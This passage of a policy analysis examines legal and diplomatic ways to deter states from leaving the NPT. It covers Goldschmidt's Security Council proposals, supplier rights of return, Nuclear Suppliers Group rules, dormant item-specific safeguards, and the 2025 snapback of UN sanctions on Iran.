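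A state in non-compliance would have to suspend all fuel-cycle activity and place each of its nuclear facilities under item-specific safeguards, which would continue even if it left the treaty. It would have 60 days to comply after the resolution on its case was adopted. If the IAEA's Director General could not report by then that it had complied, the Council would meet at once to adopt sanctions, but their severity would not be decided in advance.

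Goldschmidt also wanted each of the five permanent members to attach a statement that it did not intend to cast the only veto against sanctions on a departing state. The statement would not be legally binding.

Goldschmidt's 2020 paper, as Ford summarises it, suggested that the Council could treat every notice of withdrawal as a threat to the peace, or only a notice from a state that the IAEA had already found in violation of its safeguards obligations. Governments would accept the narrower option more easily, but it would not have covered North Korea in 1993, which gave notice before the IAEA's finding. The 2007 wording arguably would have, because it referred to the withdrawal itself and not to the notice.

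### Objections to deciding in advance

The veto would still apply to any new measure against a particular state. Goldschmidt admits this but replies that the Council would at least have to consider the case without undue delay. The events of 1993 make that reply look weak. He could give a better one based on the duties already in the generic resolution. If the Council had ordered every non-compliant state to suspend its fuel-cycle work, a permanent member could not veto that order when it applied to a friend. Exempting the friend would require a new resolution, which any other permanent member could veto. The snapback procedure for Iran later applied similar logic to sanctions.

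Governments also object that the Council should respond to crises, not legislate for all states. But the Council has legislated for all states before. Resolution 1373, adopted in September 2001, ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, ordered every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. Both created general duties with no end date. Bunn and Rhinelander cite Resolution 1540 as a useful precedent for a resolution on NPT withdrawal.

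The precedent is limited because both resolutions were aimed at private groups that few governments would defend, while a withdrawal resolution would restrict governments themselves. The Council also stated in Resolution 1540 that nothing in it should alter the rights and obligations of NPT parties, and those rights include the right to withdraw. The Council probably has the legal power to go further, since Article 103 of the Charter gives duties under the Charter priority over duties under other treaties, but it is unclear whether enough members would vote to use that power.

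Goldschmidt answers that the NPT has gaps and that any attempt to amend it would fail. He adds that his resolutions would not penalise states in good standing for what a few violators had done. That was a good answer in 2007, when the withdrawal resolution covered only states in non-compliance, but it does not fit the 2018 version, under which a state that had kept every rule would become a threat to the peace by giving notice.

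A related objection is that the Council should not set sanctions before it knows the facts. Goldschmidt replies that suspending fuel-cycle work is a precaution rather than a sanction, and he uses ElBaradei's term "probation period" for the time in which a state rebuilds confidence. A government that had to shut an enrichment plant would probably still see that as a sanction.

The strongest resistance comes from governments that want to judge each case for themselves. Ford, a former American official, argues that Russia and China tolerate proliferation when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies, and so do not want withdrawal to become too hard for states such as Iran and North Korea. He thinks both would fiercely oppose a withdrawal by an American ally. Ford is describing his country's rivals, but the Council's record on North Korea up to 2006 is consistent with his account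 of China.

The United States has had reservations too. In December 2004 Andrew Semmel, a senior State Department official, warned against "prescriptive approaches" that would require amending the treaty or create institutions that might weaken the Council and the IAEA Board. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States preferred general principles, such as continued liability for past violations. Goldschmidt's broad trigger would also require the Council to treat a threatened American ally as a threat to the peace if that ally gave notice.

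Even without a veto, a resolution needs nine votes, so the five permanent members cannot pass one alone. Ford reports that many countries in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, oppose anything that makes withdrawal harder. They argue that the nuclear powers have not disarmed and so should not hold other states to their side of the bargain. According to Ford, even proposals that would apply only to states that violate the treaty have not persuaded them.

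Automatic consequences could also make the IAEA Board more reluctant to find a state in non-compliance, as it already was with North Korea in February 1993. Goldschmidt thinks his scheme would have the opposite effect, and cites Iran. After the IAEA reported Iran's breaches in November 2003, France, Germany and the United Kingdom agreed to delay a referral in return for a voluntary suspension of enrichment. He argues that they would have had no reason to delay if referral had meant only a compulsory suspension. The Council did not adopt a binding resolution until December 2006.

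The example is plausible for a mild first step. It is less convincing once the 2018 scheme adds a 60-day deadline and then a meeting on sanctions, because Board members would know that a finding might soon lead to that meeting. Goldschmidt would reduce the Board's discretion by treating every special report from the inspectors on a state's failures as a report of non-compliance. The political pressure would then fall on the inspectors and the Director General.

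### January to April 2003 under two of the proposals

The table below assumes that the EU's procedure or Goldschmidt's 2018 resolution was already in force when North Korea announced its withdrawal.

| Date in 2003 | What happened | Under the EU's procedure | Under Goldschmidt's 2018 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | North Korea announced that it would leave the next day | The depositaries start consultations and the Council takes up the notice urgently | The notice counts as a threat to the peace and the Council meets at once |
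| 12 February | The IAEA Board found further non-compliance and referred the case | The Council and the depositaries take account of the finding | North Korea must suspend all fuel-cycle work, and the IAEA can request wider powers |
| 9 April | The Council met in private and its president voiced concern | The Council has no deadline for a decision | The Council should already have chosen measures for the exit date |
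| 10 April | The withdrawal took effect by the standard count | North Korea remains liable for past breaches | Any measures that the Council has agreed begin |

The EU's procedure would have brought the Council's discussion forward by about three months, to ten weeks before the invasion of Iraq. Members would have had to consider whether North Korea's complaints about American policy related to the subject of the treaty. They would also have discussed a special inspection, but North Korea had already expelled the inspectors. China and Russia could have opposed a condemnation in January, as they did in April. The most likely result would have been an earlier expression of concern.

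The EU's wording might not have settled the dispute over the one-day notice. It ruled out using other declarations to shorten the three-month notice period, but it did not cover suspension. North Korea relied on its formal notice of 1993, which it claimed only to have suspended.

Goldschmidt's scheme would have changed more, but its deadlines fit the North Korean case badly. If the Council had adopted a resolution on 12 February, the day of the IAEA's finding, the 60-day deadline would have fallen on 13 April, three days after the withdrawal took effect. The IAEA could have moved sooner if its 1993 finding still counted. A resolution on 10 January would then have set the deadline at 11 March, leaving 30 days for sanctions before the withdrawal took effect.

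Both calculations assume that no permanent member vetoed the resolution on North Korea. The proposed statement on the veto would have applied only to a permanent member that was alone in its opposition, and in 2003 both China and Russia opposed a condemnation. Together they could have vetoed sanctions without violating the statement, though Russia's opposition to a condemnation does not establish that it would have cast a veto. The statement might have mattered more in 1993, when China was the only permanent member that opposed a binding demand.

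Even with a deadlocked Council, North Korea would have been under a binding order to stop its fuel-cycle work from 12 February at the latest. Any further plutonium work would have violated that order, giving other governments firmer legal ground for acting against the programme more than three years before Resolution 1718. The order would probably not have stopped the work by itself, since North Korea ignored the 2006 order.

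## Could suppliers take back nuclear material and equipment?

An order to stop using a nuclear plant works only if the state obeys it, and even then the state still has the plant. Some governments and scholars have therefore proposed measures that deal with the plants and material directly. One is a right of return, which would let a supplier demand back what it had sold or insist that the buyer dismantle it. Another is continued safeguards, which would let the withdrawing state keep everything but require it to let inspectors stay.

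Both remedies can rest on agreements other than the NPT. This avoids the main difficulty with Article X.1, because a state that leaves the treaty lawfully can still be in breach of a supply contract. In *Addressing Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a working paper for that year's NPT Review Conference, thirty-nine states, including the United States, Russia and China, wrote that withdrawal does not change a state's other commitments, including promises of peaceful use that it gave in return for nuclear supplies.

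### The right of return in American agreements

The United States supplies reactors and nuclear fuel only to governments that have signed a cooperation agreement. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets out nine terms for these agreements. One of them gives the United States the right to demand its goods back if the buyer explodes a nuclear device, or if it "terminates or abrogates" an agreement providing for IAEA safeguards.

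Leaving the NPT is not on that list. Withdrawal should still trigger the right indirectly, because a comprehensive safeguards agreement ends when the state's membership does. A buyer could argue that its agreement had merely expired under its own terms. That argument is weak, since the buyer's decision to withdraw caused the expiry, but a clause that named withdrawal would rule it out. Such a clause could also let the United States act sooner. Without it, the United States would normally have to wait until inspectors lost their right of access, because safeguards stay in force during the three-month notice period. It could act earlier against a buyer that had already expelled the inspectors, if it treated the expulsion as abrogation.

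The right covers the material and equipment that the United States transferred, and any "special nuclear material" (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) that the buyer produced with them. If a buyer put its own uranium into an American reactor, the United States could claim the plutonium that formed in the fuel. Another of the nine terms applies all the same requirements to any plant that a buyer builds using sensitive American technology, and to the plant's products.

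Section 123 also requires the buyer to guarantee that the goods, and any material made with them, will stay under safeguards for as long as it controls them, even if the cooperation agreement ends. The buyer needs American consent to reprocess spent fuel, and it may store separated plutonium only at sites the United States has approved. These consent rights may be more useful than the right of return, because they can keep a buyer from stockpiling plutonium before it leaves the treaty.

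The right has several limits. A president would have to decide to use it, perhaps against a friendly government. Agreements with nuclear-weapon states don't have to include it. The president can also leave it out of any other agreement if insisting on it would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or endanger national security, though Congress must then vote to approve the agreement. Agreements from before March 1978 may lack the right. Under the U.S. Code, the president must "vigorously seek" equivalent terms for goods already supplied under those agreements.

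Other governments have wanted withdrawal itself to be the trigger. In 2005, the European Union proposed that a withdrawing state freeze all nuclear goods it had acquired abroad, then dismantle them or return them under IAEA control. Preparations would begin as soon as the state gave notice. The EU also wanted agreements for enrichment and reprocessing technology, and for other large transfers, to ban using the goods after withdrawal.

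The United States took a narrower position at the same conference. Speaking for the State Department, Horn (2005), in *NPT Article X*, wanted suppliers to reserve the right to have their goods returned or eliminated. She was concerned with states that left to make weapons or to work without inspections. Ford would put what he calls "disgorgement" provisions, which take effect on withdrawal, into every cooperation agreement. He would treat a buyer's refusal to accept one as a sign that it might want weapons and as a reason not to supply it.

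The 2015 working paper went less far. Suppliers "could" develop ways to require return or dismantling, and each would decide whether to ask for it. If a supplier did not ask, or could not take the goods back for technical reasons, safeguards would continue for the life of the goods. Russia and China backed the paper, which is somewhat at odds with Ford's view that both want withdrawal to stay easy for states such as Iran. But they gave up little, because as suppliers they could still choose not to ask for return or dismantling.

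### What the suppliers' group requires

American law does not bind Russia, China, France or South Korea when they export reactors, but all four belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates the export rules of 48 governments. Its first members began meeting in 1975, after India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a state could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The group's guidelines have no legal force of their own, and each government applies them through its national law, according to the group's description of itself in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

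The guidelines, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), provide for return only as a last resort. Suppliers should sell reactors, nuclear material and fuel-cycle equipment only to non-nuclear-weapon states with comprehensive safeguards in force. The buyer must promise that if those safeguards end, it will conclude a new agreement with the IAEA covering the goods and anything made with them. If the IAEA decides it can no longer apply safeguards, the buyer and the supplier should work out another form of verification. If the buyer rejects that too, it "should allow" the supplier to recover the goods and items derived from them.

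A departing state could draw this out for months by negotiating over a new agreement and then over verification. The rule also does not apply to contracts drawn up on or before 3 April 1992. Governments that adopted the guidelines later need to apply it only to contracts drawn up after adopting them.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its fall-back measures for failed safeguards at a meeting in Oslo in 2005, the same year Horn called for its guidelines to include a right of return. The sentence on recovering goods was in the guidelines by November 2007 (IAEA 2007). Ford writes that governments' only action on the withdrawal proposals has been the non-binding Resolution 1887 of 2009. That is slightly too harsh, since the suppliers had by then adopted a weak version of one proposal. The group generally updates its guidelines every year, but the history it published in 2026 mentions no later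 change to the rule on recovering goods.

The Zangger Committee, an older body whose 39 members interpret the NPT's own rule on exports, has no right of return. Its members set three conditions when they sell to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty: peaceful use, safeguards and controls on re-export. The NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) reproduces these conditions as the members restated them in March 2026.

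The suppliers' rules come closest to an automatic consequence in their limits on future sales. When a state's comprehensive safeguards lapse, it no longer meets the basic condition for buying nuclear goods from any member of the group, and nobody has to find it in breach or vote to punish it. The guidelines allow exceptions only for goods that a safeguarded plant needs to run safely. Horn wanted suppliers to stop selling earlier, when the state gave notice of withdrawal, if it was pursuing weapons or working outside safeguards.

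However, the group can waive the condition. In September 2008 it allowed sales to India's safeguarded civilian plants, although India had never joined the NPT and had tested nuclear weapons. In return, India made several commitments, including continuing its moratorium on testing. A large state with good relations with the main suppliers might leave the NPT and hope for similar treatment.

### Inspections that survive withdrawal

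To continue after a state withdraws from the NPT, safeguards need a legal basis that does not depend on NPT membership. Item-specific agreements provide one, because they can take effect again when comprehensive safeguards end. Specialists call these INFCIRC/66 agreements, after the document that sets out their terms.

Goldschmidt (2015), in *Securing Irreversible IAEA Safeguards to Close the Next NPT Loophole*, proposes that a state sign item-specific agreements for its nuclear plants while it is still a party in good standing. The agreements would lie dormant and cost almost nothing unless the state left the NPT, when they would take effect at once. The state could end them only if it returned the supplied items or sent them to a third state, or if the items had become useless for nuclear work or practically irrecoverable.

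The suppliers have arranged something different. Their guidelines require "effective safeguards in perpetuity" for sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Officials from several supplier countries told Goldschmidt that they planned to apply this by having the buyer promise to sign an item-specific safeguards agreement if its comprehensive one ended. If the buyer then failed to sign, the supplier could demand the goods back and carry out its own inspections in the meantime.

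Goldschmidt thinks it is unrealistic to expect a government that has just left the treaty and expelled the IAEA to sign a new agreement with the agency, return the goods, or admit inspectors from the supplier country. He is surely right about the timing, since the suppliers' plan depends on the buyer's cooperation when the buyer has the least reason to give it. He wants suppliers to require the agreement before they deliver anything.

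Goldschmidt wanted to begin with enrichment plants and plants that handle plutonium in bulk, where the danger is greatest. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands would put their plants under such agreements first, and the nuclear-weapon states would do the same with plants they already offered for inspection. Argentina and Brazil might then follow. According to Ford, by 2020 Goldschmidt wanted the agreements to be a condition of every nuclear sale. Ford favours provisions that would replace comprehensive safeguards with item-specific ones when a state withdraws, and suggests that suppliers might make these provisions a condition of sale too.

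Dormant agreements can cover more than a right of return, because a state can sign them for plants it built itself. They would also give a firm legal basis to the EU's principle, repeated in the 2015 working paper, that peaceful plants must stay in peaceful use after withdrawal. A departing state that wanted weapons would have to either break its agreement or take the time to build new plants outside safeguards.

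Critics have asked why a state ready to abandon the NPT would respect another agreement. Goldschmidt replies that withdrawal can be lawful and even legitimate, so a departing state may care about staying within the law. Leaving an item-specific agreement would be an undeniable violation, and he expects it to bring lasting international sanctions. But those sanctions depend on the Security Council, which imposed none on North Korea in 1993 or 2003. His reply is more convincing for a government that wants to keep its trade and reputation than for one that has already given up on both.

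Critics also ask why a state with no plan to leave should sign. Goldschmidt answers that nobody can guarantee what a country will want decades from now. That gives its neighbours a good reason to want the agreement, but the state itself has less reason to sign, because it would permanently give up an option and get little in return. Suppliers can offer a reactor or an enrichment plant as a reward for signing, but this incentive doesn't work on a state that builds its own.

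### Getting the goods back

How easily a supplier could recover its goods depends on what they are. Fresh reactor fuel and unused equipment can be shipped back much as they were delivered. Used fuel is intensely radioactive. It has to cool under water before anyone can ship it, and then it needs heavily shielded containers and a country willing to take it. A power reactor that has operated for years cannot practically be sent back, so "return" would mean shutting it down and dismantling it, which takes years, on a site the withdrawing state controls.

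The supplier may not want the items back either, because it would have to accept radioactive waste, perhaps against opposition at home, and would lose a customer. This is probably why the 2015 paper proposed lifetime safeguards as a fallback for items that the supplier could not accept. But a state that refuses to hand over its fuel may also refuse to admit inspectors.

If the state refuses, a supplier acting alone cannot lawfully enter the country to retrieve the goods. It can treat the refusal as a breach, cut off further trade and ask others to do the same. Horn pointed out that the Security Council could order the return under Chapter VII, but any permanent member could veto that order, including one that was itself the supplier. Goldschmidt's generic resolution of 2007 would avoid a new vote by ordering the surrender in advance, at least for states already in non-compliance. The Council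 would still need a way to make the state comply.

The parties would also argue over payment, because a country may have spent billions on a reactor and come to depend on its electricity. Section 123 gives the United States the right to demand goods back but sets no price, and neither do the suppliers' guidelines, so the parties have to agree on compensation in each contract or argue about it afterwards. A state that left lawfully, with a clean record, would have a fair claim to compensation. Cheating would make that claim much weaker, but the state could still keep the goods until someone paid.

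None of these clauses can recover knowledge. The EU listed "technologies" among the things a departing state should stop using, but engineers who have learned to run a plant cannot give back what they know. Designs also spread easily. Goldschmidt quotes a 2008 IAEA finding that much of the sensitive information from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan was in electronic form. The suppliers' guidelines address this problem before the sale. Members exporting enrichment plants that use established technology should avoid, as far as practicable, handing over the design and manufacturing know-how, and should sell the equipment on terms that prevent the buyer from copying it.

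There is little experience to show how a demand for return would go. As precedent, Horn cited the IAEA's statute, which lets the Agency withdraw material and equipment supplied for its own projects if the recipient breaks its safeguards agreement and does not correct the breach in a reasonable time. She gave no example of the Agency or a supplier doing so, and neither Goldschmidt's 2015 article nor the working paper of the 2015 NPT Review Conference cites one. A supplier may have used such a right, but these proposals are not based on a case in which it worked.

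Stopping new deliveries is far easier than recovering old ones, because a supplier can do it without anyone's permission. A country that runs imported reactors on imported fuel would have to find another fuel supplier or eventually shut the reactors down. But this pressure builds slowly, because a reactor can run for a year or more on one load of fuel and the operator may have spare fuel. A state could make a weapon in that time if it already had the nuclear material.

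### What a right of return would have reached at Yongbyon

North Korea's main nuclear site is at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. The table lists the country's main holdings there in early 2003, on the generous assumption that every foreign supplier had the right to demand the return of what it had supplied.

| Held at Yongbyon | Origin | Could a supplier have claimed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research reactor and critical assembly, with their fuel | Soviet Union | Yes |
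| Reactor that produced the plutonium | Home-built from a published British design | No |
| Fuel for that reactor | Probably made largely from North Korean uranium | Largely no |
| Spent fuel unloaded in 1994, and the plutonium in it | Product of the home-built reactor | No |
| Fuel fabrication plant | Home-built | No |
| Reprocessing plant | Home-built | No |
| Larger reactor, unfinished | Home-built | No |

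A supplier's right to take back what it had provided would have covered North Korea's research installations but not its plutonium programme. North Korea may have bought parts abroad for its own plants, but a supplier can reclaim only what a contract covers. The British design that North Korea used was public, so nobody had transferred it under an agreement, and even a clause on copies like the one in section 123 would not have applied.

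The suppliers' present rule would probably have had even less effect. The Soviet Union provided the research reactor long before April 1992, so the sale would be exempt. Russia inherited any claim, and would have had to press it while it was resisting even a Security Council condemnation of North Korea.

Continued safeguards would have covered much more. If North Korea had signed dormant item-specific agreements for every plant at Yongbyon in 1992, they would have taken effect on 10 April 2003, the date its withdrawal took effect by the standard count. By then North Korea had restarted the plutonium-producing reactor, and its refusal to admit inspectors would have been a continuing violation whether or not it had validly left the NPT. The IAEA could have reported this to the Security Council, but another report would have strengthened the legal case without giving China or Russia any new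 reason to act.

North Korea would also have had to agree. It had been slow to accept even ordinary safeguards, and its plutonium plants had no foreign supplier, so no one could have required permanent safeguards as a condition of sale.

A right of return would cover much more in a country that buys its reactors and fuel abroad, but it might still not cover the enrichment and reprocessing plants that matter most for a bomb. Suppliers already hold back from selling these plants, so a state that wants them often has to build its own or buy parts secretly, and in either case no supplier has a contract to enforce.

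## Could sanctions follow without a new vote?

A supplier can claim back only what it sold, whereas sanctions can also hurt a state that built its own plants. They cut into its trade, finances and arms purchases, and other governments can impose them without its cooperation. But UN sanctions normally need a new vote, which any permanent member of the Security Council can veto. Most proposals for collective penalties kept that vote. The Council has removed it once, for Iran, through a procedure called snapback.

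### Proposed penalties for leaving

Horn, setting out the American position in 2005, wanted the Security Council to meet promptly after a notice of withdrawal, examine the events the state cited, look for remedies short of withdrawal and consider every measure the Charter allows. The IAEA Board would separately consider suspending technical assistance and reporting any unresolved safeguards problems. Governments with intelligence services and the means to intercept shipments could use them against the departing state to stop secret transfers of weapons technology.

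Under Horn's proposal, the Council would meet after any notice of withdrawal, but only states that left after breaking the treaty or in order to build weapons would face penalties. A state that had complied with the treaty and had no plans to build weapons would face little more than questions. The penalties weren't automatic, since the Council would still have to vote on sanctions and each of the other bodies would make its own decision.

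The United States kept the same focus in its 2007 working paper, which the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will lists as *Article X of the NPT: deterring and responding to withdrawal by Treaty violators*. A month after the paper's release, an American speaker conceded in a speech carried by the news site Scoop that the NPT's review meetings could do little directly to toughen the consequences of such withdrawals. The meetings could help governments agree on common positions, but the governments would then have to act on them elsewhere.

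The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, had published its own study, *Universal Compliance*, in March 2005. The day after Horn's speech, Cirincione (2005) wrote in *No Easy Out* that the American position closely paralleled the study's recommendations. He had co-written the study, so his comparison is some evidence that Carnegie, too, relied on the Council, the IAEA and the suppliers to impose penalties case by case. Cirincione described the American penalties as applying to "any state that withdraws", which is broader than what Horn had said.

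Goldschmidt has also proposed suspending military cooperation, which would deny a government arms, spare parts and training without cutting its people off from ordinary trade. If the Council included the suspension in one of his generic resolutions, it would bind every state without another vote. The suspension would apply to every withdrawing state under his broad 2018 trigger, but only to known violators under his narrower 2007 one. It would work only if the withdrawing state's main arms supplier complied, and that supplier might well be a permanent member of the Council.

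The choice of trigger matters because the next state to leave may not be a violator. According to the preface to Goldschmidt's 2020 paper, Crown Prince Mohammad bin Salman had announced that Saudi Arabia would leave the NPT if Iran turned out to be developing nuclear weapons. Penalties aimed only at violators would not deter Saudi Arabia if it had kept the rules. Penalizing every state that leaves might deter it, but would punish it for reacting to Iran's breach.

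In practice the Council has waited for a nuclear test before imposing sanctions. Mutalov counts eleven Chapter VII resolutions on the North Korean programme. The first followed the nuclear test of 2006, three years after North Korea's withdrawal in 2003. The Council tightened the sanctions most in 2016 and 2017, as North Korea tested more powerful weapons and launched more missiles.

### How Resolution 2231 reversed the veto

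In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal was called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Western governments worried that if Iran cheated after the UN sanctions had gone, Russia or China could block new ones.

The Council's answer was to lift the old sanctions on terms that allowed them to come back. It adopted Resolution 2231 unanimously, and the text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The procedure has five steps:

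1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal's commitments. It doesn't need a finding from the IAEA.
2. The notification starts a 30-day clock. Any Council member may submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
3. The Council votes on the draft before the 30 days end.
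4. If the Council adopts the draft, the relief continues. If it does not, the provisions of six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
5. The notifying state can halt the process at any point in the 30 days by informing the Council that the issue has been resolved.

Council members vote on whether to keep the sanctions relief, so a veto restores the sanctions instead of blocking them.

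| | Ordinary sanctions resolution | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| What members vote on | Imposing sanctions | Keeping sanctions lifted |
| If a permanent member vetoes | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| If fewer than nine members vote in favour | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| If the Council does nothing | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

A permanent member that takes part in the deal can therefore restore the sanctions alone by sending the notification and then vetoing the draft. Germany, which has no veto, would need an ally that has a veto or enough opposition to keep the draft below nine votes. The resolution lets the Council "decide otherwise" before the sanctions return, but that decision would need its own resolution, which the notifying state's ally could also veto.

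Russia and China gave up a good deal of power by voting for this procedure, but only within narrow limits. It applied only to Iran. All of Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption day, unless the old sanctions had already returned. Paragraph 27 ruled out treating the deal's provisions as a precedent for any other state or for rights and duties under the NPT. Both governments had voted for all six of the earlier resolutions, so they knew which sanctions could return.

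A general snapback for NPT withdrawal would lack that last advantage. Most states that might leave have no suspended sanctions to restore, so the Council would have to agree on a package of penalties in advance. Goldschmidt's scheme does not go that far, because it leaves the severity of the sanctions to be decided later. Timing would be less of a problem, since a 30-day countdown would fit within the three-month notice period and leave about two months in which the state was under sanctions and still bound by safeguards.

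The drafters would also have to define who could start the countdown to sanctions. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018 but tried to use snapback in 2020. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and therefore gave it a "fixed right" to use snapback, whatever had happened to the deal. Most other Council members rejected the argument, and in practice the sanctions stayed lifted.

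### Thirty days in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, the three European governments in the deal, had a strong case that Iran was no longer complying with it. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) summarises the IAEA's findings. Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments under the deal in February 2021. It then enriched uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent, and built up a stockpile nearly 50 times the permitted size. Iran blamed the American exit from the deal and the Europeans' failure to make up for it. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

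The Europeans notified the Council on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before the procedure expired. They had offered to drop the matter if Iran met three conditions, which Russia's delegate listed as renewed contact with the IAEA, disclosure about its enriched uranium and constructive talks on the wider dispute. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on inspections, and Russia and China presented it as serious progress. France's delegate disagreed, complaining that cooperation had not resumed and that Iran would not reveal where some 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were.

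The decisive vote, on 19 September, was on a draft to keep the sanctions lifted, which South Korea had submitted as Council president. Mishra (2025) reports in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that four members voted in favour (Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan), nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The nine were Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

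The draft fell five votes short, so no veto was needed to defeat it. But snapback still made the difference, because Russia or China could have vetoed sanctions if the same nine members had proposed them under the ordinary rules.

A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025), members split as before, with four in favour, nine against and two abstentions. Some opponents were open to more time, but Slovenia wanted precise conditions attached and Sierra Leone wanted concrete steps with deadlines. The 30 days ended on 27 September, and the UN Secretariat notified member states that the old resolutions applied again.

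### Whether the sanctions legally exist

Russia, China and Iran hold that the notification was void. Russia's delegate told the Council on 26 September, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Iran and Russia argued that the Europeans could not invoke Iran's breaches because they had broken their own promises under the deal. They also argued that the Europeans had skipped the deal's required dispute procedure. In a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated, Russia maintained that snapback has to start with a referral under the deal. The Europeans replied that they had begun the procedure on 14 January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed it the same day.

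The wording favours the Europeans. Resolution 2231 only "encourages" the participants to settle disputes through the deal's own procedures, and does not require a notifying state to have kept to the deal itself. Russia's appeal to general principles of law has some merit, since a state that breaks an agreement has a weak claim to enforce it. But the drafters knew that each side might accuse the other of cheating, and they still made the trigger depend on what one participant "believes".

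Whether the sanctions expired depends on whether the notification was valid. If it was valid, the old sanctions returned in September 2025, and the clause ending Resolution 2231 in October could not remove them. If it was void, the whole arrangement ended on 18 October 2025, and the sanctions ended with it. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) shows that both camps still held these positions eight months later. The resolution does not name anyone who could settle the dispute.

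### A year without a working committee

According to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), the restored measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals with Iran and penalise work on its ballistic missiles. Snapback brought these measures back without Russian or Chinese consent, but much of the work of supervising them requires that consent.

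The Council oversees the sanctions through the 1737 Committee, named after the resolution that created it in 2006. On 12 March 2026, Russia and China objected to a Council meeting on the committee's work, but the Council overruled them in a procedural vote by eleven to two, with two abstentions (The Express Tribune, 2026). The committee still has no chair, because members have to agree on one and have not done so. The dispute has also delayed the choice of chairs for the Council's other committees. The ten elected members and five incoming ones called this the longest such delay in the Council's history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026).

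The committee is also supposed to have a panel of experts to investigate violations. In April 2026 the UN Secretariat proposed eight candidates, and diplomats said China and Russia rejected them all. On 17 September the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the draft. The British ambassador said afterwards that the sanctions remained "fully in force" for every UN member (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). By 1 October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

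It is therefore hard to tell how far governments have applied the sanctions. A US government editorial on VOA accuses Russia of violating one of the restored resolutions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. The United States has been at war with Iran since February 2026, and there is no UN panel to check the accusation. If the accusation is true, it illustrates the weakness of Goldschmidt's arms cut-off, since the supplier was a permanent member of the Security Council that denied having any duty to stop.

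Some of the pressure on Iran doesn't depend on snapback. On the day of the September veto, the US Treasury and State Departments targeted two companies they accused of helping Iran evade sanctions. The United States had lifted some of its own sanctions under the deal but kept the rest throughout. Snapback gives willing governments a common legal basis for such measures and makes clear to their banks and shippers that the duty comes from the UN. It has much less effect on a government that rejects the procedure.

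The way Russia and China lost their veto only partly explains this, because a permanent member can also stop cooperating with sanctions it once supported. Russia voted for the sanctions on North Korea in 2006 under the ordinary procedure, and in March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored them. Snapback made the problem worse by giving Russia and China a legal argument for rejecting the restored sanctions without admitting to a breach.

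### Could penalties drive a state out?

Another objection is that a state expecting an automatic penalty for a breach may decide to leave the treaty, which would also free it from inspections. The negotiators of the 2015 deal knew part of this risk, since Resolution 2231 notes Iran's statement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the deal. Iran's foreign minister threatened to leave the NPT in January 2020, the same month that the Europeans started the dispute procedure, and Iran threatened withdrawal again over snapback in 2025.

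A year after the sanctions returned, Iran had not given notice of withdrawal, although withdrawal bills were pending in its parliament. This is weak evidence for either side, because the threat may have been a bluff or Iran may be saving it for later. No one can separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the June 2025 bombing and the war that began in 2026, which gave Iran much stronger reasons to reconsider its membership. Inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium since the June attacks, so the breakdown in monitoring began before the sanctions returned.

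North Korea's case gives the objection more support. In its 1993 withdrawal statement, North Korea predicted collective sanctions that nobody had yet imposed. Automatic sanctions would have made that prediction more certain, though they might also have made North Korea think harder about refusing inspections.

A penalty for withdrawal gives a state a reason to stay in the treaty, but a state already penalised for a breach has less to lose by leaving. Breaches still need a penalty, because otherwise a violator could safely build up its programme inside the treaty. But there is a case for making that penalty reversible and keeping a heavier one for withdrawal. Resolution 2231 made its penalty reversible by letting the notifying state call off the process if the parties resolved the issue. Goldschmidt, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2018), similarly distinguished between violators. He would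 report a cooperative violator to the Council "for information purposes only", as the IAEA did with Libya in 2004, and ask the Council to act against one that concealed its work.

Snapback restored all six resolutions at once, for breaches of the 2015 deal, while Iran was still in the NPT. So if Iran now gives notice of withdrawal, it already faces the only UN sanctions that could return without a new majority, and Russia or China can veto any others.

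## What have the Security Council and the review conferences agreed?

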